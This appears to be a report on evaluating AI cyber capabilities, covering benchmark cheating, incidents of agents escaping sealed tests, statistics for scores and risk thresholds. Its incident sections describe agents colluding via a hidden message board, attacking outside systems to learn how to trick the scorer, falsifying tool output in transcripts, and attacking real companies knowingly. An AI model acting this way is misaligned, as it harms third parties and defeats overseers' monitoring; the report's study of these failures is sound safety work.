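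Finally, testers should disclose how they checked for cheating and, where they can, publish the transcripts. Users of SWE-bench Verified found that agents could look up future fixes in the software's version history. Because the benchmark's website hosts transcripts of past entries, people could work out how much the loophole had affected the rankings. When the tasks are secret, CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of the transcripts or at least describing how they were reviewed.

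### Agents that reached real systems

Some agents have also gone outside the test. In an early example from UK AISI's cheating study, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. It did no damage, but it set off a security alert.

In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

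An agent had set up the board after concluding that its task had no legitimate solution. Within hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark, but they worried that the scoring program would disqualify them for using it. According to their reasoning text, the most common reason for joining the break-in was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it.

The incident also exposes a weakness in transcript review. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified a tool's output, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases the investigators saw were obvious trials. A careful forgery could mislead both a judge model and a human reader, so testers also need records that the agent cannot alter, such as network logs kept outside its environment.

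OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but its agreement with the investigators limited them to studying the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

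In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. Only an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment.

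In the incident that led to the replay studies described earlier, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

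One agent also left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not fully independent. This affects the measurement as well as safety, because a success may have depended on what an earlier agent left behind.

### Explanations for the incidents

The three organisations all set difficult goals and rewarded persistence. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But the prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. It had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

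Anthropic changed its account of its own incidents within a month. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blamed poor security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because false information can explain why Opus 4.7 began its attack but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

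The same post describes an experiment that links these incidents to cheating. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in those simulations. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more likely to attack other systems, though Anthropic does not consider it the only cause of the incidents.

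UK AISI received both praise and criticism. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed that attack on 21 July, four days before the first of UK AISI's incidents, so their criticism has some merit. UK AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

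### Closing the network and watching the run

UK AISI stopped the affected tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and then announced three changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the institute is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It is also redesigning its tests on the assumption that an agent may exceed its instructions, and adding extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

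Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them once it had rules for those organisations. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model. Before the test, evaluators should confirm that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment. They should also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear if somebody has left a connection open. In that case, "You do not have internet access" would be false and may convince the model that everything it finds is part of the simulation. An order also worked better than statements of fact in UK AISI's replay study.

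Live monitoring is hard in a hacking test because even a well-behaved agent spends its time attacking systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says most existing monitors would flag these legitimate attacks too. A monitor therefore has to check whether each target is in scope as well as detect attacks. The harmful actions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

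False alarms also distort the score. If a monitor wrongly stops one action in 10,000, it cuts short about 1% of runs that last 100 actions, but nearly 10% of runs that last 1,000. This affects the longest tasks most, as a tight token budget does. Testers can reduce the distortion by saving each run's state so they can resume it after a false alarm, and by reporting stopped runs separately from failures.

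### What an isolated test leaves out

Cutting the internet connection also makes tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their purpose without it. When CAISI reviewed what its agents had done online, it found that they most often installed ordinary software. They also consulted manuals and a public database that helps with code-breaking puzzles. An agent without these resources may fail where a criminal with the same model would succeed, so a low score in an isolated test is weaker evidence of safety.

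CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but it lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites. This seems better than one rule for all tests, because the need for a connection varies even within a single attack. In the ransom case, an agent already inside the simulated network mainly needs standard tools, which the ministry can supply in advance. Researching the target company requires web pages, but saved copies will do. The ministry could also run some tasks both with and without access to approved sites. If the scores barely differ, it has little reason to accept the risk of a connection.

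A closed network can still leak information between test runs. OpenAI's agents had set up their message board on an internal server that stored software, so each run should have its own copy of any files the agents would otherwise share. Agents can also learn about their testers. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

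## Turning scores into estimates

Once testers have fixed the faults in a test and dealt with any cheating, they have a count, such as 158 questions right out of 198. How they should interpret it depends on what they want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to them.

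Suppose the ministry tests a model on a hundred known flaws in mail servers. If these are the only unrepaired flaws in the software the country's hospitals use, the ministry needs to know the model's benchmark accuracy. If it wants to know how the model would handle flaws that nobody has reported yet, it needs generalized accuracy, and the hundred flaws are only a sample. The best estimate is usually about the same in both cases, but the margin of error differs.

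### Two margins of error for one score

For generalized accuracy, a simple 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*],

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on the 198 science questions of the benchmark GPQA-Diamond has a margin of about 5.6 points either way, so its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

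The square root without the 1.96 is the standard error. Some reports print this after the ± sign, which makes the results look about twice as precise to a reader who expects a 95% interval. In its report on GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI gives the model's score on 285 hacking puzzles as 39.3 ± 2.9, where 2.9 is one standard error. The 95% interval is 39.3 ± 5.7.

The simple formula allows for two kinds of luck. The testers might have picked unusually easy questions, and the model might have done better on the chosen questions than it usually would. The first kind doesn't affect benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that the formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

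Testers can separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs by running each question several times. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, *W* the average variance between runs of the same question, *k* the number of runs per question, and *n* the number of questions. The standard error is √[*W*/(*kn*)] for benchmark accuracy and √[(*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*] for generalized accuracy.

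A hypothetical model always solves 70% of the 198 questions, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average score is 80%, *B* is 0.11 and *W* is 0.05.

| Runs per question | 95% margin for these questions | 95% margin for all questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 4.6 points |

With enough repeated runs, testers can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. Extra runs soon stop improving the estimate of generalized accuracy, because repeating a question doesn't show how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark. Halving the 5.6-point margin would take about 800 questions. Treating ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions would wrongly shrink the margin to 1.8 points.

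Repeating questions helps more on some tasks than on others. NIST compared two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

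Even a correct interval for generalized accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The interval therefore covers other questions that would pass this filter, which may not resemble the questions scientists ask. It also doesn't account for leaked questions or a badly chosen prompt.

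A comparison between two models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest if both models answered the same questions. Suppose one model gets 158 of the 198 questions right and another gets 146. If the testers treat these results as unrelated, the difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of error of 8, so the second model might be the better one. Suppose also that the first model alone solved 18 questions, the second alone solved 6, and they were both right or both wrong on the other 174. Comparing their answers question by question reduces the margin to about 5 points, so the first model is probably better. This margin is for generalized accuracy. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

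### When there are only ten or twelve runs

Agent tests are often too expensive to run hundreds of times, and the simple formula fails when there are few runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs, so the formula gives a success rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. The margin can't be zero, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time would also have a good chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

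An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a result at least as bad would be equally rare. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower limit *r* satisfies *r*¹² = 0.025, so it is about 74%.

| Result | 95% exact interval for the true rate |
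|---|---|
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (a newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 26% to 88% |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3 on The Last Ones) | 0.3% to 45% |

If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

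*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved the range in 1 of 10 attempts. The best closed models in earlier tests had solved it in 6 and 7 of 10. The interval for 7 of 10 is 35% to 93%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. There can still be a real difference when intervals overlap, and a gap as large as 1 against 7 would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps, averaging 17 of the 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

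If a model never succeeds, testers usually want only an upper limit on its true success rate. After *n* failures, the highest rate *r* that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* is about 3/*n*. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 was tested on the 41 flaws in the benchmark ExploitBench and never built a program that could run any code the attacker chose. Its true success rate could therefore be as high as about 7%, though the best models succeeded on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the earlier test with simulated hacking challenges, Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, so the true rate at which it attempts them could be as high as 1%.

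These limits are valid only if the runs are independent and the tasks are a fair sample. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, so the 7% limit does not apply to mail servers. The 12 runs on Zero Energy are what NIST would call repeated runs of one question. The interval from 74% to 100% therefore applies only to Zero Energy, and results from one range are not enough to calculate how much success rates vary between ranges.

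### Models that share information between questions

Testers can get more out of limited data with a generalized linear mixed model. In its basic form, the chance *p* that an AI model solves a particular question follows

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ability − difficulty,

where *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The statistical model also assumes that the difficulties of all the questions follow a common distribution, usually a bell curve. This assumption allows results on one question to improve the estimates for the others. If most questions turn out to be of middling difficulty, for instance, two failures on a new question are more likely to be bad luck than a sign of extreme difficulty.

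Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals, the simple formula gave the widest, and a method that averages repeated runs without a mixed model fell in between.

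The mixed model also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to which questions the models missed, either because people and AI models find different questions hard or because the labels were inaccurate. An evaluator who used the labels to choose a "hard" subset would have ended up with questions that were not especially hard for AI models.

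The extra precision comes from the assumptions. If half the questions are trivial and half nearly impossible, a single bell curve describes their difficulty badly and the narrow intervals may be wrong. NIST notes that mixed models also provide ways to check some of these assumptions, and that these checks can reveal problems in a benchmark's design.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI's framework for more complicated data, which accounts for the several layers in evaluation results. Runs belong to questions, questions to narrow topics, and topics to broad domains such as reasoning or cybersecurity. The statistical model estimates all the layers together and pulls each estimate part of the way towards its group's average, a technique called partial pooling.

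Suppose an agent succeeds about 40% of the time in most areas of hacking, and testers count this background as four successes in ten attempts. The agent then succeeds in 3 of 3 attempts in a new area. The pooled estimate for that area is (4 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 54%, which is more believable than 100%. After 30 successes in 30 attempts, the estimate would be 34/40, or 85%, because the new results outweigh the background.

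According to Luettgau and colleagues, this approach keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points, whereas the rule of thumb for t-tests, a common way of comparing averages, is at least 20 to 30 per group. Needing fewer data points could save a lot of money, since a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. Luettgau and colleagues add that methods which ignore the layers tend to exaggerate differences between models. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that five trials per task were enough for its estimates to track results from 80 trials.

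HiBayES is Bayesian, which means that testers state beforehand how plausible they consider different success rates, then update this with the data. They can then calculate the probability that a model's true rate is above some level. For example, a developer might promise to act if a model can solve more than 25% of a certain kind of task. If testers considered all rates equally plausible beforehand, a model that solves 24 of 100 tasks has about a 44% chance of being above 25%, and one that solves 26 has about a 62% chance. If the developer looked only at the scores, it would act on the second model but not the first, although the evidence about them is nearly the same.

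Partial pooling can lead safety tests to understate a danger. If the agent in the example really is exceptionally good in the new area, its three successes were some evidence of that, and the pooled estimate of 54% is too low. Testers should report the raw count alongside the pooled estimate and spend any remaining budget on more runs in that area. The method also takes more skill than a t-test, because testers have to choose the starting assumptions and check that the calculation has worked.

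### One scale for many tests

CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking listed eight separate benchmark scores for each of several models, without margins of error. On one mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%, a gap of less than one problem on a 58-problem test. GPT-5 was far ahead on hacking puzzles. Readers had to decide how much each result should count.

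CAISI's newer reports put all the results on a single scale using item response theory, the method from educational testing described earlier. CAISI's version has one number for each AI model and one for each task. Written in the points that CAISI uses, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*ability* − *difficulty*)/400)).

Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, and each 200-point increase multiplies them by about 3.2. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points stronger has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solves the task 76% of the time, and one 400 points stronger solves it 91% of the time. But a 200-point increase raises a 1% chance only to about 3%, so a large improvement in ability can barely change the success rate on very hard tasks.

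CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, with a 95% margin of error of 28. GPT-5.5 had 1,260, Opus 4.6 had 999 and GPT-5.4 mini had 749. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is within the combined margin of error, so CAISI reasonably treats the two as similar.

A common scale lets evaluators compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough, but the estimate for a model with few results has a wider margin of error. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selective set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider interval than the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the puzzles in one set, so CAISI used the same statistical method to estimate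 its results on the rest and listed its score for the set as 32%.

More elaborate versions of item response theory give some tasks more influence than others, so two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores depending on which questions they missed (*Position*, 2025). CAISI's version gives every task the same weight, so if two models take the same tasks, only the number of right answers affects their scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. Equal weights make the scale easier to explain, but they require assuming that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well, which real tasks don't.

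Item response theory was designed for exams with many students and few questions, whereas AI testing has few models and many questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods of fitting the item response model sometimes became too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could rank AI models unreliably when there were few of them or when their abilities formed clusters. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, which is few by the standards of school exams. The simulations give reason to doubt that a margin of 28 points covers all the uncertainty, though they don't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong.

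### How many months open models trail

Evaluators estimate how far a new open-weight model trails closed models by finding a closed model with about the same score and counting the months between their releases. CAISI and UK AISI have both done this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

| Institute | Open-weight model | Subject of the tests | Closed model at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
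| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The best-known figures, CAISI's eight months and UK AISI's four to seven, cover different models and subjects. CAISI's is for DeepSeek V4 Pro across cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while both ends of UK AISI's range are for GLM-5.2 on cyber alone. Where their tests overlapped, the two institutes agreed that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

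CAISI's two overall figures, eight months and then six, are also hard to compare because CAISI left abstract reasoning out of the second calculation. DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% in that domain, against 79% for GPT-5.5, so leaving it out may explain some of the Chinese developers' apparent gain.

UK AISI's figures depend on judgements that two models are "comparable", which is harder to show than that they differ. It gave each model five attempts at 70 separate tasks and ten runs on a range. With 70 tasks, two models could differ by several points without anybody noticing. GLM-5.2 matched the older closed models at all four levels of difficulty, but the top level has only eight tasks. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has fewer of them, so the seven-month figure, which is based on the ranges, is less certain than the four-month figure, which is based on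 the tasks.

Other estimates suggest that open models are further behind on cyber than in general. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, more than four months behind. The choice of tests seems to affect the estimated lag at least as much as the choice of subject.

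The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the date it is counted to. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model with the same score on a general index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, which shows how quickly its developer, Moonshot AI, caught up. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best freely available abilities were then 93 days old.

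On UK AISI's three new ranges, the same model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Counting to the release of its weights, it is four to five months behind, roughly twice the lag on Raschka's index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Before that, it had narrowed from a lag of between six and ten months for open-weight models released in most of 2025. Even when the gap is steady, the models people can download become more capable, and the latest open-weight model matches the level closed models reached after some unusually large jumps in the spring.

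### Disputes over CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's estimate puts it six months further behind. Almost all of that difference comes from which tests each side used, and it is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after GPT-5 and scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, which CAISI places near GPT-5. At that pace, frontier models gain nearly 60 points a month, so a 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of progress.

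CAISI's selection and weighting of tests arguably favour a long lag. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took three tests in mathematics and only one each in cyber and abstract reasoning. The cyber and abstract reasoning tests therefore each had far more influence than any one mathematics test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on those two tests, but within about 3 points of it on the mathematics tests. The lag would probably be shorter if each test had equal weight. Outsiders also can't check the results on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private.

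The scaffold is a further problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see whether rankings would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds. They measure the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark as

*M* / [*M* + *Q*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*ts*)],

where *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *Q* reflects how far particular tasks suit particular models, *S* does the same for scaffolds, *R* is the remaining noise, and *t* and *s* are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. A value of 1 means that noise plays no part. More tasks shrink every source of error except *S*/*s*. If *S* is as large as *M* and testers use one scaffold, reliability can't rise above 0.5 however many tasks they add, whereas four scaffolds would allow 0.8.

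In the real data, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for models combined with a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. CAISI used one standard agent for all its agent tests, so its results are a more reliable measure of how DeepSeek V4 Pro performs in that agent than of how good the model is.

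CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, especially as DeepSeek chose what to put in its own report. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. The scaffold affects only three of the nine benchmarks, because the others are question sets. Results from Hardy and colleagues support CAISI's pooling of different tests. They projected that, for ranking models across varied agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

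Committing to the tests in advance rules out choosing them to suit the result, but it doesn't make them representative. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on tests that its developer had not reported. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known benchmarks, or the model may be weaker at the skills measured by the tests CAISI added. The hacking puzzles are public, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the gap. CAISI could narrow the dispute by recalculating the lag with each benchmark left out in turn, and with a second scaffold. If the lag stayed between seven and nine months, the critics would have few objections left.

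A lag of eight months on one date does not show whether the gap is growing, shrinking or steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* nevertheless presents the report as evidence that Chinese models are losing ground. To show a trend, CAISI would need lags for several models measured with the same tests. It does draw separate trend lines for American and Chinese models, and in the GLM-5.2 report it shades the range of straight lines that fit each country's results. If parallel lines would also fit inside the shading, the results do not show that the gap is growing.

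## From test results to a judgement of risk

Suppose a government ministry's testers find that a new model takes over their simulated company network in 60% of runs, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Even if this score is well measured, the ministry still has to judge how much harm the ability will cause and whether the country can tolerate it.

### The Network's six aspects

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six aspects of a good assessment. The table applies them to the ransom case.

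| Aspect | What it demands | What the ministry would do |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Results that lead to proportionate measures, for example through a tolerance level set in advance | Decide before testing what expected loss would justify a warning to hospitals |
| Transparent | Open methods and results, as far as possible | Publish how the testers ran the model, but no working attack programs |
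| Comprehensive | Several methods, and a link from each finding to real harm at the scale on which people will use the model | Count the help that defenders get from the model too |
| Multistakeholder | Advice from subject experts and from people the risk affects | Consult insurers, police and hospital computer staff |
| Iterative | New assessments at regular intervals, before and after release | Repeat the work when the model changes or attacks increase |
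| Reproducible | Enough documentation for outsiders to repeat the work | Keep the prompts, settings and code |

Some of these demands conflict. Outsiders can't fully reproduce a test of a new attack program without the program, and anyone with the program can use it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes asks for transparency and reproducibility only as far as possible, which suggests that these two demands are the first to be relaxed when secrecy matters.

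One compromise is to give a few outside organisations access, though everyone else still has to trust them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

Repeatedly revising an assessment also makes it harder to reproduce. Within three weeks of publishing its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had corrected a set of medical scores and updated some of its alignment tests. An assessment that covers every downstream effect and consults everyone affected may be finished too late to inform the decision it was meant for.

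### Capability thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer must take a stated measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the model's risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

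In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

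OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws mentioned earlier, but OpenAI suspects contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

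OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. It also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

This evidence is strong, but it doesn't settle whether Astra met the definition. Two targets are hardly "many", and the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI took the cautious view that Astra did meet it, which makes sense because test scores are a lower bound on ability. Another developer could apply the same definition to the same results and decide that its model fell short.

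Numerical thresholds also leave room for judgement. To decide whether a model reaches the High level in biology, OpenAI compares its scores on four tests with those of human experts. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80% and Astra scored 63%. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. This adjustment increased the number of tests on which Astra passed the threshold from two to three.

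*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report for SaferAI, raises the most serious objection to this approach. A capability threshold does not measure risk, so nobody can use it to work out how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the safeguard is good enough. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the definition of Critical gives no way to tell whether 91.5% is enough.

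Critics may also distrust thresholds that a company sets for itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-August that the company was revising its framework just after Astra had neared the Critical level. The suspicion seems misplaced here, since the definition of Critical was the same in August and September and OpenAI applied it to its own product. The new monitoring also requires about 20% extra computing. But nothing would have stopped the company from choosing a laxer definition.

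The best argument for thresholds is that they allow a fast response. OpenAI announced stricter controls the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, without first estimating how much damage the model might do. A threshold works well as an alarm, but to decide whether the response is adequate, a government also needs some estimate of the harm that remains.

### Quantified risk models

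The simplest estimate of harm multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = attacks per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt one ransom attack a year, and a successful attack costs €50 million. Without AI, 2% of the attacks succeed, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × €50 million, or €20 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 5%, the expected loss rises to €50 million a year.

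The ministry is unlikely to know the new success rate so exactly. If the rate could be anything from 2% to 12%, the expected loss lies between €20 million and €120 million. If the rate is 5% but the number of groups could be anything from 15 to 25, the range is only about €38 million to €63 million. The ministry should therefore pay for an uplift trial before it tries to count the groups more accurately.

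The range also changes the central estimate. If every rate between 2% and 12% is equally likely, the average is 7%, and the expected loss is €70 million rather than €50 million. A ministry that used only its best guess of 5% would ignore that the rate could be further above 5% than below it.

Murray and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to nine kinds of cyber attack. They split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, which gives four factors. They also broke the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each kind of attack, they first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using intelligence on past attacks, and had an expert review the figures.

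To add the effect of AI, they linked each factor to scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed disagreements with the others and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. A computer drew a value for each factor from an expert's ranges, combined the values into a yearly loss and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

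The human experts did this for only one of the nine kinds of attack. To make estimates at a larger scale, the researchers had language models simulate the experts and asked one human to look for implausible values. The language models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but they often predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, so a risk model that uses their estimates may understate the risk.

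In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it. All four factors contributed to the increase. The ministry's calculation is too simple because it assumes that AI doesn't change the number of groups. If easier attacks drew in ten more groups, the expected loss at a 5% success rate would be €75 million.

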